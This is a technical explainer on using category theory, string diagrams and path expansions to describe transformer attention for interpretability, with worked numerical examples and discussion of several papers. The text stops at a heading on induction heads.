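# Category theory and compositional descriptions of transformers as tools for interpretability

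## Transformers, categories and string diagrams

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of symbols by repeatedly mixing information between positions. Most current language models are transformers. Engineers know every operation in the network because they wrote the code, but training produces a very large set of numbers that nobody chose. Knowing the operations doesn't explain why the trained network gives one answer rather than another. Interpretability researchers try to explain this.

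Category theory is the mathematics of processes and how they compose. It began in algebraic topology, and logicians, computer scientists and physicists later took it up. *Towards a Categorical Foundation of Deep Learning* (Crescenzi, 2024) surveys its more recent use in machine learning, where researchers have no general theory of deep learning and find good designs largely by trial and error. Crescenzi gives the usual reason for looking for one in category theory, which is that neural networks are modular and category theory describes modular systems.

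Some researchers also want to use category theory for interpretability. Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, argue that without a formal framework nobody can objectively verify or compare explanations of a network's inner workings. Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI*, want to make precise the common intuition that models with explicit categorical structure are easier to understand than black boxes. Most of this work consists of definitions and theorems, with few experiments, and it is an open question how much of it concerns the behaviour of any trained model. Judging that requires knowing how one attention head works and about four mathematical definitions.

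### From text to vectors

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are whole words or pieces of words. It then replaces each token with its embedding, a row of numbers from an embedding matrix that has one row for each token in the vocabulary. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer for machine translation. Its English–German system had a vocabulary of about 37,000 tokens, and the embeddings in its base model had 512 entries.

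From then on, the model keeps one running vector at each token position, called the residual stream. Every later component takes its input from the stream and adds its output back, so at any depth the stream is the original embedding plus the sum of everything earlier components have added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) base their analysis in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* on this fact. After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields one score per vocabulary entry. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities for the next token by exponentiating each score and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so that the results are positive and sum to one.

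### One attention head, by hand

An attention head is the part of a transformer layer that moves information between positions. It has four weight matrices. Multiplying a position's vector x by the first three, W_Q, W_K and W_V, gives that position's query, key and value. Stack the queries of all positions as the rows of a matrix Q, the keys as K and the values as V, and the head computes

softmax(QKᵀ/√d) V

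where d is the length of a query or key vector and the softmax acts on each row separately. Row i of QKᵀ holds the dot products of the query at position i with every key. After the softmax that row has become a set of weights, and position i receives the average of the values under those weights. The fourth matrix, W_O, carries the result back into the residual stream.

If the entries of a query and a key are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, their dot product has variance d, and dividing it by √d reduces the variance to 1. Vaswani and colleagues added this scaling because they suspected that large dot products push the softmax into a region where its gradients almost vanish, which would hamper training.

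Suppose three tokens have the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). W_Q and W_O are identity matrices, which leave vectors unchanged, W_K doubles the first entry of a vector, and W_V swaps the two entries. The query at position 3 is then (1, 1), and the calculation for that position is as follows.

| Position | Vector | Key | Value | Score with query 3 | Score / √2 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
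| 1 | (1, 0) | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 2 | 1.414 | 0.284 |
| 2 | (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | 1 | 0.707 | 0.140 |
| 3 | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (1, 1) | 3 | 2.121 | 0.576 |

The weighted average of the values is 0.284 × (0, 1) + 0.140 × (1, 0) + 0.576 × (1, 1) = (0.716, 0.860). The head adds this to the stream, so position 3 now holds (1.716, 1.860).

Elhage and colleagues stress that the four matrices form two pairs with separate roles. W_Q and W_K determine which positions the head takes information from, while W_V and W_O determine what it moves, given the attention weights. Changing W_V would therefore leave the last column of the table unchanged.

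### What a full transformer adds

A language model that predicts the next token must not use later tokens. The causal mask prevents this by setting the scores of all later positions to minus infinity before the softmax, which gives them weight zero. In the example, the mask has no effect on position 3, which comes last. Position 2 can use only positions 1 and 2 under the mask, so its output changes from (0.802, 0.599) to (0.670, 0.330).

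Attention alone also ignores token order. Swapping the first two tokens leaves the output at position 3 unchanged at (0.716, 0.860), since a weighted average does not depend on the order of its terms. Vaswani and colleagues therefore added to each embedding a positional encoding, a vector that depends only on the position. They used sine and cosine waves, and got nearly identical results with learned vectors.

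A layer contains several heads that run in parallel with different weights. The 2017 base model had eight per layer, each with queries, keys and values of length 64. The original description joins the eight results into one long vector and multiplies it by one large output matrix, but Elhage and colleagues show that this equals giving each head its own output matrix and summing the results. Heads in the same layer therefore contribute to the stream independently.

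A feedforward block follows the heads. It acts on each position separately, multiplying the vector by one matrix, applying a nonlinear function to every entry (in the original model, one that replaces negative numbers with zero), and multiplying the result by a second matrix. Normalisation controls the size of the vectors. The standard version subtracts the mean of a vector's entries, divides by their standard deviation, and then rescales and shifts each entry by learned amounts. Vaswani and colleagues normalised after each block, whereas modern models normalise before it (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*). The three-token example omits normalisation because, before the learned rescaling, it would turn every two-dimensional vector with unequal entries into (1, −1) or (−1, 1), preserving only which entry was larger.

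### Categories, functors and natural transformations

A category consists of objects and arrows (morphisms) between them. Whenever an arrow f ends at the object where an arrow g begins, the category contains a composite g∘f, "first f, then g". Composition must be associative, and every object must have an identity arrow, which leaves any arrow it is composed with unchanged. Abramsky and Tzevelekos (2011), in *Introduction to Categories and Categorical Logic*, give sets and functions as a first example. In another of their examples, the objects are the natural numbers, an arrow from n to m is an n × m matrix, and composition is matrix multiplication. In this category, a head's value matrix in the 2017 base model is an arrow from 512 to 64, its output matrix is an arrow from 64 to 512, and their composite is an arrow from 512 to 512. Arrows need not be functions or matrices. For example, the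 numbers with their usual order form a category with exactly one arrow from a to b when a ≤ b, and none otherwise.

The choice of category limits what a description can contain. *Self-Attention as a Parametric Endofunctor* (O'Neill, 2025) uses vector spaces and linear maps, so it leaves out softmax and layer normalisation, which are not linear. The scores are not linear in the stream either. In the example, doubling the third vector raises its score with itself from 3 to 12. Tull and colleagues use a broader category, whose objects are the spaces ℝⁿ and whose arrows are all functions between them, including softmax. But because this category admits every function, membership in it gives little information about any particular function.

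A functor is a map from one category to another that preserves identities and composition. One functor from matrices to functions sends each number n to the space ℝⁿ and each matrix to the function "multiply a row vector by this matrix". It preserves composition because multiplying by W_V and then by W_O gives the same result as multiplying once by the product W_V W_O. Another functor sends each set X to the set of pairs of its elements and each function f to the function that applies f to both members of a pair.

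A natural transformation relates two functors, F and G, between the same categories. It consists of an arrow from F(X) to G(X) for each object X of the first category. For every arrow f from X to Y, these arrows form a square with F(f) and G(f). The square must commute, meaning that both routes from F(X) to G(Y) give the same result.

Copying is an example of a natural transformation. The copy function sends x to the pair (x, x), and it relates the functor that changes nothing to the functor that forms pairs. If we copy 3 and then double both members, we get (6, 6), which is also what we get if we double 3 and then copy the result. The square commutes in this way for every function, so copying is natural. It does not commute for random processes such as a coin toss. If we toss one coin and copy the result, the two copies always agree, but if we toss a separate coin for each copy, they agree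 only half the time. A claim that some map in a model is natural can therefore be wrong.

### Processes side by side

The composition described so far only runs in sequence, but a transformer also performs many operations in parallel. A monoidal category adds a second operation, written ⊗, that places objects and arrows side by side, and a unit object that stands for having nothing there. For functions, f ⊗ g takes a pair (x, y) to (f(x), g(y)). For matrices, one version of ⊗ places the two matrices as blocks along the diagonal of a larger one. Two 2 × 2 matrices then become a 4 × 4 matrix that acts independently on the first two and last two entries of a vector.

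Sequential and parallel composition must satisfy the interchange law, (h ⊗ i)∘(f ⊗ g) = (h∘f) ⊗ (i∘g). Running f and g in parallel, then h and i in parallel, must equal running "f then h" in parallel with "g then i".

String diagrams are drawings of such composites, with wires for objects and boxes for arrows. Boxes joined end to end are composed in sequence, and boxes side by side are composed under ⊗. Both sides of the interchange law produce the same drawing, as do both bracketings of a composite of three arrows, so anyone working with the drawings doesn't have to apply these laws as separate steps, as *String Diagrams for Quantum Foundations, Computing and Natural Language Processing* (2026) points out. Drawing tensor calculations this way goes back to Penrose's 1971 work in physics, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026).

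Machine learning papers already contain many diagrams of boxes and arrows. According to *An Introduction to String Diagrams for Computer Scientists* (Piedeleu and Zanasi, 2023), string diagrams have a formal theory of how to take them apart and put them together, which ordinary graphical models usually lack. Like programs, string diagrams follow a grammar, which specifies a list of basic boxes, each with fixed types of input and output wires, and rules for joining them. One can therefore define and prove things about a diagram piece by piece.

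### The three-token head as a diagram

The diagram for the output at position 3 reads from left to right. Three wires enter, one per token, each of type ℝ². The first two wires each split in two, with one branch entering a box K and the other a box V. The third wire splits in four. Three of its branches enter a box Q, a box K and a box V respectively, and the fourth continues unchanged along the bottom of the page.

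The wire from Q and the three wires from the K boxes enter a box S, which takes dot products, divides by √2 and applies the softmax. One wire of type ℝ³ carries the three weights from S to a box M, which also receives the three wires from the V boxes and computes the weighted average. M's output passes through a box O, and a box marked + adds the result to the untouched fourth branch. A wire of type ℝ² leaves this box on the right.

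The drawing is syntax. It shows how a model's parts are wired together and contains no numbers from the worked example. Semantics assigns a function to each part, trained weights included. In the example, it assigns "double the first entry" to K and "swap the entries" to V. Training determines the functions for Q, K, V and O, while S, M and + are the same in every head of this size. K appears three times in the drawing but receives one function, so the drawing also shows that all positions share their weights.

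A functor makes the link between diagrams and functions exact by mapping the category whose arrows are all the diagrams one can build from these boxes to the category of functions. Because functors preserve composition, choosing a function for each basic box fixes the function of every diagram. Tull and colleagues call a diagram language together with such a functor a compositional model. Their transformer diagrams have a fixed input length, as does the one here, so a fourth token would need another K, another V and a larger S.

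The same syntax can give different behaviour under different semantics. If K is assigned the zero matrix, all scores become zero, all weights become one third, and the head's output changes from (0.716, 0.860) to (0.667, 0.667), but the diagram stays the same. The same diagram can therefore describe a head that favours certain tokens and a head that averages them all equally.

Different diagrams can also represent the same function. Piedeleu and Zanasi describe a computationally intensive process g whose result a later process uses twice. One diagram copies the input and runs g on each copy, while another runs g once and copies the result. For ordinary functions the outputs agree, by the naturality of copying, but the second diagram takes half the computation. Similarly, one can draw V and O in an attention head as separate boxes or merge them into one. At the sizes of the 2017 base model,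 the separate matrices have 65,536 entries in total and the merged matrix has 262,144, so nobody would run the merged version, but Elhage and colleagues find it easier to reason about.

Some facts follow from the wiring alone. With the causal mask in place, the diagram for position 2 has no wire from token 3, so token 3 cannot affect position 2 whatever the weights are. The diagram for position 3 has a wire from token 1, but whether token 1 affects position 3 depends on the weights. If V is assigned the zero matrix, for example, token 1 has no effect.

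### Four questions for a formal account

Researchers who study trained networks already have methods that do not need categories, and three of them serve as comparisons.

In probing, researchers train a small classifier, called a probe, to predict some property, such as the grammatical number of a noun, from a model's internal activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information, but does not show that the model uses it.

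Researchers use circuit analysis to look for the components and connections in a trained network that carry out a particular behaviour. They aim to reverse engineer the network, which Elhage and colleagues compare to recovering readable source code from a compiled program.

Causal abstraction relates a network to a simpler causal model of the same task and requires interventions on the two to have matching effects. In the typical experiment, called an interchange intervention, researchers replace an internal value computed on one input with the corresponding value from another input and observe the output.

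All three yield claims about a particular trained network that experiments can disconfirm. Four questions help determine whether a categorical account does the same or does something else.

1. Does it cover the real architecture, softmax included? Drop the softmax from the three-token head, use the scaled scores directly as weights, and the output is (2.83, 3.54) instead of (0.716, 0.860). A theorem about the simplified head is a theorem about another function. Simplification can still be worth the price if its authors are open about it: Elhage and colleagues mostly study models with no feedforward blocks, and call the omission a major weakness.

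2. Does it depend on the trained weights? A statement that holds for every choice of weights also holds for a freshly initialised network that produces gibberish. It may be true and useful to a designer, but it cannot explain why training produced one behaviour and not another.

3. Does it predict anything that could turn out false? Gauderis and colleagues concede that a description of a component as "a mathematical function" would be valid in their framework, and trivial, and they add a stricter requirement to exclude it. A claim that disabling a given head will ruin a given skill is riskier, and for that reason worth more.

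4. Has anyone shown that it helps people analyse a model? Good evidence would be a mechanism that somebody found by means of the formalism, or a comparison with analysts who worked without it. A diagram alone is weak evidence. Tull and colleagues, who draw transformers as string diagrams themselves, observe that the internal components, attention heads among them, typically come with no prior interpretation.

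## Drawing attention layers as string diagrams

The diagram of the three-token head works only for three tokens. Language models accept sequences of many lengths and run many heads in many layers, so a drawing with one box per operation grows too large to read. In *On the Anatomy of Attention*, Khatri, Laakkonen and colleagues (2024) designed a notation that keeps diagrams small and still records the details. They wanted to compare the many variants of attention that engineers have proposed, and used the notation to set up an experiment on 14 of them.

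### Ticks, dashed boxes and levels of detail

As before, wires stand for spaces ℝⁿ and boxes for functions between them. These diagrams add small labelled ticks across the wires. Each tick stands for one index of a tensor, which is an array of numbers with any number of indices (a vector has one, a matrix has two). A wire with ticks labelled s and d carries an s × d matrix, for example one vector of length d for each of s tokens.

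A dashed box marks one operation that runs many times in parallel on different data. Khatri and colleagues call it a SIMD box, short for "single instruction, multiple data". The three K boxes of the three-token head become one K box inside a dashed box labelled s, where s can be any sequence length. A dashed box can also show a value passing from each repetition to the next. It then describes a recurrent network, which reads tokens in order and keeps a memory as it goes. Boxes are filled if they have learned parameters and empty otherwise.

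A diagram of this kind represents a family of functions, one for each choice of sizes. The input length can therefore vary, whereas it is fixed in the transformer diagrams of Tull and colleagues.

The same notation works at several levels of detail. The most detailed transformer diagram in *On the Anatomy of Attention* gives every size and every learned array, including the parameters of each normalisation step, so a programmer could write code from it. To turn it into an overview, Khatri and colleagues keep only the attention mechanism and reduce all sizes to two colours, one for numbers the designer fixes before training and one for the sequence length. They also treat every learned part as a universal approximator, a box that can become any function with the given inputs and outputs.

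The last change hides detail and also makes the overview describe a larger family of models. In the model of Vaswani and colleagues, queries, keys and values are linear functions of the stream, while the overview allows any function in their place.

### Axes and broadcasting

Abbott (2024) begins *Neural Circuit Diagrams* by criticizing the original transformer paper, whose figures and equations don't make clear which axis the softmax acts along. In the three-token head, the softmax acts on each row of the score matrix, and the output at position 3 is (0.716, 0.860). If it acted on each column instead, position 3 would get the weights 0.446, 0.401 and 0.576, which add up to 1.42, and the output would be (0.977, 1.022). Abbott also points out that keys and values can come from a sequence of a different length than the queries, which the original figures don't show.

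Neural circuit diagrams give every axis of a tensor its own wire, so two wires side by side can mean two different things. They can be separate vectors, say of lengths 3 and 4, which hold 7 numbers in total and which a program can copy or delete individually. They can also be the two axes of a 3 × 4 matrix, which holds 12 numbers, and deleting one axis has no comparable meaning. Ordinary string diagrams use a single operation, ⊗, for both. Khatri and colleagues cite a theorem that one such operation can support both free copying and the full calculus of tensor networks only in a trivial category. Abbott therefore draws a dashed line between separate pieces of data and no line between the axes of one tensor.

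Abbott and Zardini (2024), in *Functor String Diagrams*, supply the category theory behind these diagrams. They treat an array as a function that assigns a value to each index. Each index set defines a functor that sends a set X to the set of arrays over that index set with entries in X, and a function f to the operation "apply f to every entry". If the index set has two elements, the functor forms pairs. Engineers call the operation broadcasting. In the diagrams, an axis wire that runs past a box means that the box acts separately at every index of that axis.

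The functor law then means that applying f to every entry and then g to every entry gives the same array as applying g∘f to every entry. Selecting an entry is a natural transformation because applying f everywhere and then picking out the fifth entry gives the same result as picking out the fifth entry and then applying f to it. An index can therefore slide along its wire past any box that the wire bypasses. Abbott and Zardini also use the Yoneda lemma, a basic theorem of category theory, which implies that every natural way of turning one array into another amounts to choosing, for each new position, an old position to copy from.

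Both notations include softmax and normalisation, so they describe the architecture that people actually train. Khatri and colleagues accept that Abbott's diagrams are unambiguous in principle but think that so much detail defeats the purpose of drawing them. They also object that earlier notations only let a reader replace part of a diagram with an equal part. An engineer may want to know that two architectures differ by a single added connection, but because the two compute different functions, a calculus of equations cannot describe how they are related.

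### A rewrite that is not an equality

Their remedy is a rule they call an expressivity reduction. It replaces a filled box with inputs A and outputs B by any composite of boxes that also goes from A to B, and the composite may contain further filled boxes. For instance, replacing a learned function f(x) with x + g(x), where g is a new learned function, adds a residual connection around g.

The justification is the universal approximation theorem, which Cybenko proved in 1989. A feedforward network with one hidden layer can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes, if the layer is wide enough. A sufficiently large learned box could therefore imitate any composite that replaces it. Khatri and colleagues idealise this by assuming the box can become any function exactly.

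The rule can be applied in only one direction, so it is not an equality. Suppose a box can become any function from numbers to numbers, and the rewrite replaces it with "multiply by a learned number w". The old model could compute every function that the new one can, but the new one cannot compute x² for any value of w.

The rewrite preserves the input and output types and the wiring outside the box, and the old family of functions still includes the new one. It does not preserve the function that a particular trained network computes. If training turned the box into x², the rewrite supplies no value for w, and training the new model from scratch may produce different behaviour. A circuit that researchers found in the first network may not exist in the second. The approximation theorem doesn't help here, because it shows that suitable weights exist but not that training would find them.

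Khatri and colleagues prove that their rewrites are compatible with the dashed-box notation, so the order in which one uses them doesn't matter. The proof treats each universal approximator as a hole of a fixed type, to be filled by a function. It does not yet cover two separate holes that must be filled by the same function. They call this extension conceptually straightforward but technically involved.

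Their own examples need that extension. One starts from the attention mechanism that Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio built for a recurrent translation network and arrives at transformer attention. Along the way, they remove the recurrent connections, specify the scoring function as a scaled dot product, and push a learned box through a copy, which produces two boxes with shared weights. They also replace the hidden states with the input, a step that no expressivity reduction justifies. They present the sequence as a plausible reconstruction of how one design could lead to the other, and say that it is not meant to be highly rigorous.

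### From softmax attention to the linear transformer

The derivation of the linear transformer is cleaner. Write qᵢ for the query at position i, and kⱼ and vⱼ for the key and value at position j. The head's output at position i, before the output matrix, is

zᵢ = Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ) vⱼ / Σⱼ sim(qᵢ, kⱼ)

where sim(q, k) = exp(q·k/√d). This is the usual softmax formula, written out for one position. The derivation then takes three steps.

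1. Forget the formula for sim, and leave a slot for an unspecified similarity function.
2. Fill the slot with sim(q, k) = φ(q)·φ(k), where φ is some function that turns one vector into another.
3. Move the brackets. Apart from the division, the output is now (φ(Q)φ(K)ᵀ)V, and because matrix multiplication is associative this equals φ(Q)(φ(K)ᵀV).

The third step explains the name. With the brackets on the left, the computer builds a matrix with one entry for every pair of positions, or a million entries for a thousand tokens. With the brackets on the right, it builds φ(K)ᵀV, whose size doesn't depend on the number of tokens. Time and memory then grow in proportion to the length of the text instead of its square. In the diagrams, no wire carries two ticks labelled s any more, which shows the saving.

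The three-token head shows which steps change the function. In their experiment, Khatri and colleagues use a common choice of φ that sends each positive entry x to x + 1 and every other entry x to eˣ. The query (1, 1) becomes (2, 2), and the keys become (3, 1), (1, 2) and (3, 2). The similarities are 8, 6 and 10, so the weights are 0.333, 0.250 and 0.417. The output at position 3 is (0.667, 0.750), whereas softmax attention gave (0.716, 0.860).

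The third step moves the brackets. The products of keys and values add up to a 2 × 2 matrix with rows (4, 6) and (4, 3), and the transformed keys add up to (7, 5). Multiplying both by the query (2, 2) gives (16, 18) and 24, and the quotient is again (0.667, 0.750). This step is an equality, so it leaves every output unchanged.

Softmax attention fills the diagram's open slot with the exponential of a dot product, while linear attention fills it with a similarity function built from φ. Both are special cases of the same diagram, but neither is a rewritten version of the other. No φ with finitely many entries reproduces the exponential of a dot product exactly, so swapping the similarity function in a trained model changes its outputs.

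Khatri and colleagues extend this into a family tree. Its root is a general diagram they call "primordial attention". Its descendants include linear transformers, which vary the similarity function; sparse attention, which varies the positions each query can use; and variants that multiply the attention weights by a bell-shaped window. The tree classifies designs by how they can be derived from the root and contains no trained weights.

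### Fourteen attention mechanisms on one task

Khatri and colleagues then asked whether the structure of an attention mechanism affects its performance. They selected five building blocks that recur in published designs. Two come from softmax attention, where one produces the attention matrix and the other applies it to the values. Another two do the corresponding jobs in linear attention. The fifth merges two streams of data with a feedforward network.

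They listed every mechanism that one can assemble from at most five blocks, with one sequence going in and one coming out. A mechanism could copy its input any number of times as long as it used every copy. They discarded mechanisms that merely run two simpler ones in sequence. Where two of their rewrites showed that one diagram was a needlessly large version of another, they discarded the larger. This left 14 mechanisms, among them the original softmax attention and linear attention. (Crescenzi gives the number as eleven, but the paper itself lists 14.)

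The researchers put each mechanism into an otherwise standard transformer with a causal mask, four heads per layer, a residual stream of 512 entries and feedforward blocks of width 2,048. They trained versions with one to five layers from scratch on the Penn Treebank, a corpus of English text with a vocabulary of about 10,000 words in this setup. Each model trained for 20 passes through the data with 35 words of context and a separately tuned learning rate. The linear variants were unstable in training, so the researchers added a normalisation step after each attention block. They also computed queries, keys and values with small neural networks instead of the usual matrices, so even the "original" mechanism in the comparison was modified.

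The measure was perplexity on held-out text, where lower is better. A model with a perplexity of 76 is on average as uncertain about the next word as if it were choosing among 76 equally likely words. The best score came from a mechanism labelled M11 with four layers. Khatri and colleagues compare that score with published results on the same corpus.

| Model | Test perplexity |
|---|---|
| M11, four layers (best of the 14 mechanisms) | 76.16 |
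| LSTM, a recurrent network (2014) | 78.4 |
| Transformer-XL (2019) | 54.55 |
| Mogrifier LSTM (2019) | 44.9 |
| GPT-2, without training on this corpus (2019) | 35.76 |
| GPT-3, without training on this corpus (2020) | 20.5 |

All 14 mechanisms performed about equally well. The gap between the best and the worst was smaller than the range of scores any single mechanism got as the researchers tuned its training settings. They saw no obvious connection between a mechanism's structure and its score, although M11 came first, slightly ahead of softmax attention in second.

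Khatri and colleagues draw two possible conclusions. One is that the popular explanations of why transformers work, in which queries are matched to keys, describe something inessential, and any expressive way of exchanging data between tokens would do. In support, they mention FNet and MLP-Mixer, which mix information between positions without attention. The other is that structure does matter, M11's small lead is real, and a computer search could find much larger mechanisms that perform better still.

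The experiment gives some evidence that softmax attention has no special advantage in small models on short texts, but it doesn't show that structure doesn't matter in general. A context of 35 words hardly tests whether a mechanism can retrieve something from far back in a document, a task on which linear and softmax attention could well differ. The models are small and score far below the stronger systems in the table. All 14 use softmax attention, linear attention or both, so none shows how a model without attention would do. Tuning also changed the scores more than the choice of mechanism did, so the experiment could not have detected a modest effect of structure.

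Perplexity is an average over many words, and two models with equal averages can make mistakes on different words and reach the same answers by different internal steps. Khatri and colleagues compared scores without looking inside the trained models, so their result also leaves open whether a softmax head and a linear head learn similar mechanisms.

### What the wiring proves, and what it leaves open

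Some statements about behaviour do follow from a diagram, and the causal mask is the best example. In the three-token head, token 3 could not affect position 2, and the same argument applies to a model of any depth.

Khatri and colleagues treat a mask as a way of copying and arranging data before the attention step. With a causal mask, position i receives keys and values only from positions 1 to i, so no path within a layer runs from a later token to position i. The feedforward blocks, normalisation and residual additions act on each position separately, so they add no paths between positions. If every position depends only on tokens up to its own after some number of layers, the same is true after the next layer, because position i combines vectors from positions 1 to i, and none of these depends on a token after i. The property therefore holds after every layer. It holds for all possible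 weights, because an output cannot vary with an input that has no path to it.

This proof needs a diagram that shows the mask by leaving out the forbidden wires. If wires instead ran from all tokens to the softmax box, and the box set the forbidden scores to minus infinity, the diagram would represent the same function. But it would contain a path from token 3 to position 2, so the conclusion would depend on knowing what happens inside the box. The compact notation uses a single wire for the whole sequence, so a reader has to unfold it into separate positions before starting the proof.

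Programmers can use this result to test their code. If changing the last word of a prompt changes an earlier position's vector by more than rounding error, the code has a bug. The wiring also limits how far information can travel. If each head could use only its own position and the one before it, information would move forward at most one position per layer, so a two-layer model could not use anything more than two tokens back.

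These statements are all about what cannot happen. When a path exists, what information passes along it depends on the weights, as the earlier example with a zero key matrix showed. Changing the weights can reverse the ranking of a head's attention scores without changing the diagram. If W_K in the three-token head changes sign, the scores for position 3 become −2, −1 and −3, the largest attention weight moves from token 3 to token 2, and the output becomes (0.716, 0.424).

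### Deriving fast attention for GPUs

Questions about computing time and memory use depend much less on the weights, and the diagrams have led to measured results on these questions. A graphics processor (GPU) has a large, slow memory and a small, fast one close to its arithmetic units. A straightforward attention program writes the whole matrix of scores to the slow memory and reads it back. FlashAttention, a widely used algorithm, avoids this by processing the tokens in chunks. *FlashAttention* (2022), the paper that introduced it, reports a limitation: every new variant of attention needs its own hand-written low-level program, which may not transfer from one GPU design to another.

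*FlashAttention on a Napkin* (2024), by Abbott and Zardini, uses neural circuit diagrams to derive algorithms of this type. Colours and labels added to the diagrams show which level of memory holds each piece of data and how an axis is split into chunks. Theorems about composite operations then yield outlines of efficient algorithms for matrix multiplication and attention, with estimates of how fast they should run.

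The central idea of *Accelerating Machine Learning Systems via Category Theory* (Abbott, Kamiya and colleagues, 2025) is streaming. A function on lists is streamable if one can compute its value on a longer list from its value on the first part and the remaining items. A streamable function followed by a final step also counts as streamable. Softmax attention qualifies because the program only has to keep two running totals, one of the values multiplied by their exponentials and one of the exponentials.

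In the three-token head, after two tokens the totals for position 3 are (2.028, 4.113) and 6.141. Adding the third token brings them to (10.370, 12.455) and 14.483. Dividing the first total by the second gives (0.716, 0.860), the same result as before, without storing the full row of weights.

Abbott and colleagues prove that attention remains streamable with any normalisation of a certain general form in place of softmax. They use this result to remove the exponential, which GPUs compute slowly. Their "spherical attention" divides each score by the square root of the sum of the squared scores. This allows negative weights, which suit the intended application to networks of genes that promote or suppress one another.

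They followed the diagram to write a program for it, then timed the program on an Nvidia A100 GPU. It ran up to 3.6 times as fast as PyTorch, the standard software library, and came within 5% of the speed of FlashAttention-2 on sequences of about 41,500 positions. It reached around 200 trillion operations per second, or 64% of the chip's peak.

These are real gains, but spherical attention is a different function from softmax attention. In the three-token head, its weights are 0.535, 0.267 and 0.802, and the output is (1.069, 1.336). The timing runs used random queries, keys and values, so they measure speed but not how well a model trained with spherical attention would perform. It is also hard to tell how much the diagrams contributed, because Abbott and colleagues wrote the program by hand and included a memory optimisation that their diagrams can't yet express. They hope to automate the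 process, but they would first need a machine-readable format, since a person currently has to interpret the drawings.

### Do the diagrams help readers?

The main benefit Abbott promises is clearer communication, and current papers leave room for improvement. *Structuralist analysis for neural network system diagrams* (2021) surveys the figures in papers from leading conferences on language processing and finds little consistency in notation or level of abstraction. Abbott cites a 2019 study by Raff in which 63.5% of 255 machine learning papers could be reproduced without the original code, and papers with more equations were less likely to be reproducible.

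Neither study tested whether formal diagrams would help. The survey examined drawings, not their readers. Raff's correlation may arise because papers with many equations describe more difficult methods. Abbott offers diagrams of several architectures and a notebook of matching code as evidence for his notation. This supports the claim that the diagrams contain enough detail to program from, but not that readers understand them faster or make fewer mistakes.

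Crescenzi, who favours the categorical approach in general, finds both notations hard to read and wonders whether they are worth the trouble, since the simple figure in the original transformer paper seems to convey the basic ideas better. To make the diagrams easier to read, Abbott annotates them and folds sections into single symbols, while Khatri and colleagues rely on their overview level. A direct test would be to give some engineers the original figure and others a formal diagram, ask everyone to write the code, and count errors such as a softmax along the wrong axis.

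## Circuits as sums of composed matrices

A string diagram shows where a head's weight matrices sit, but not their trained values. In 2021, Elhage and colleagues studied those values by rewriting small transformers as sums of matrix products, one for each route from input to output, and looking for the products that mattered in trained models. Their work shows how far compositional reasoning can go with linear algebra and no category theory. Later categorical work redescribes such circuits as parametric maps, which are functions that take weights and data as separate inputs.

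### Two matrices for each head

Stack the stream vectors of all positions as the rows of a matrix X. The queries are then XW_Q and the keys XW_K, so the scores, before scaling, are

(XW_Q)(XW_K)ᵀ = X(W_Q W_Kᵀ)Xᵀ

W_Q and W_K appear only through their product W_QK = W_Q W_Kᵀ, the query-key matrix. It turns the vectors at two positions into one score, and thereby determines where the head looks. If A is the matrix of attention weights, the head's output is

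A(XW_V)W_O = AX(W_V W_O)

and the output-value matrix W_OV = W_V W_O determines what the head moves. In the three-token head, W_QK has 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and W_OV swaps the two entries of a vector. Moving the doubling from W_K to W_Q would change the keys and queries of the first and third tokens but leave W_QK, and so the head's behaviour, exactly as it was. A key vector therefore has no meaning apart from the queries it meets.

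A multiplies X from the left and mixes positions, while W_OV multiplies X from the right and acts on each position separately. Elhage and colleagues write the pair as A ⊗ W_OV, where ⊗ is the Kronecker product. This product differs from the block-diagonal operation described earlier but obeys the same interchange law, which they use to merge a chain of heads into one.

### Expanding a model into paths

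Let the matrix T represent the text, with a single 1 in each row to mark which vocabulary entry stands at that position. Write W_E for the embedding matrix and W_U for the unembedding matrix. For a model with one attention layer and no feedforward blocks or normalisation, the next-token scores are

T W_E W_U + Σ_h A_h T W_E W_OV^h W_U

The first term is the direct path. It depends only on the current token, so it can hold no more than statistics about which token tends to follow which, such as "Obama" after "Barack". Every other term belongs to one head. Its matrix W_E W_OV^h W_U has a row and a column for each vocabulary entry, and each number in it gives the effect of attending to one token on the score of another. (A head attends to a position when it gives that position a large weight.)

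Elhage and colleagues read these matrices in a trained one-layer model and found that 10 of its 12 heads mostly copied tokens. They also explained a type of mistake that they frequently saw in the weights. Suppose one head raises the probability of both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". Its query-key matrix relates "keep" to "in" and "at", and its output-value matrix relates "keep" to "mind" and "bay". Neither matrix relates all three words, so the head must also raise the probability of "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind".

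A second layer reads a stream that the first layer has already changed. Write X₀ for the embeddings, W_h for the output-value matrix of a first-layer head h, and W_g for that of a second-layer head g. The first layer produces X₁ = X₀ + Σ_h A_h X₀ W_h, and the second adds Σ_g A_g X₁ W_g. Substituting the first formula into the second gives

X₂ = X₀ + Σ_h A_h X₀ W_h + Σ_g A_g X₀ W_g + Σ_g Σ_h A_g A_h X₀ W_h W_g

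With 12 heads per layer, this sum, called the path expansion, has 1 + 12 + 12 + 144 = 169 terms. Each of the last 144 terms passes through one head in each layer. Elhage and colleagues call these terms virtual heads because each behaves like a single head with attention pattern A_g A_h and output-value matrix W_h W_g. For example, two heads that each attend to the previous token combine into a virtual head that fetches information from two tokens back.

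The formula is linear in X₀ when the attention patterns are held fixed, but the patterns themselves depend on X₀ through the softmax. Elhage and colleagues therefore imagine running the model twice. The first run records the attention patterns, and the second reuses them whatever the input, so its output is a linear function of the tokens.

Suppose the first vector in the three-token head changes from (1, 0) to (2, 0). If the attention weights stay at their recorded values, the head's output at position 3 changes from (0.716, 0.860) to (0.716, 1.144). If the head recomputes its weights, token 1's weight rises from 0.284 to 0.620, and the output is (0.380, 1.546). The expansion gives the exact output for the text that produced the recorded patterns, but it predicts the effect of changing that text only to the extent that the patterns stay the same.

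### How two heads produce induction

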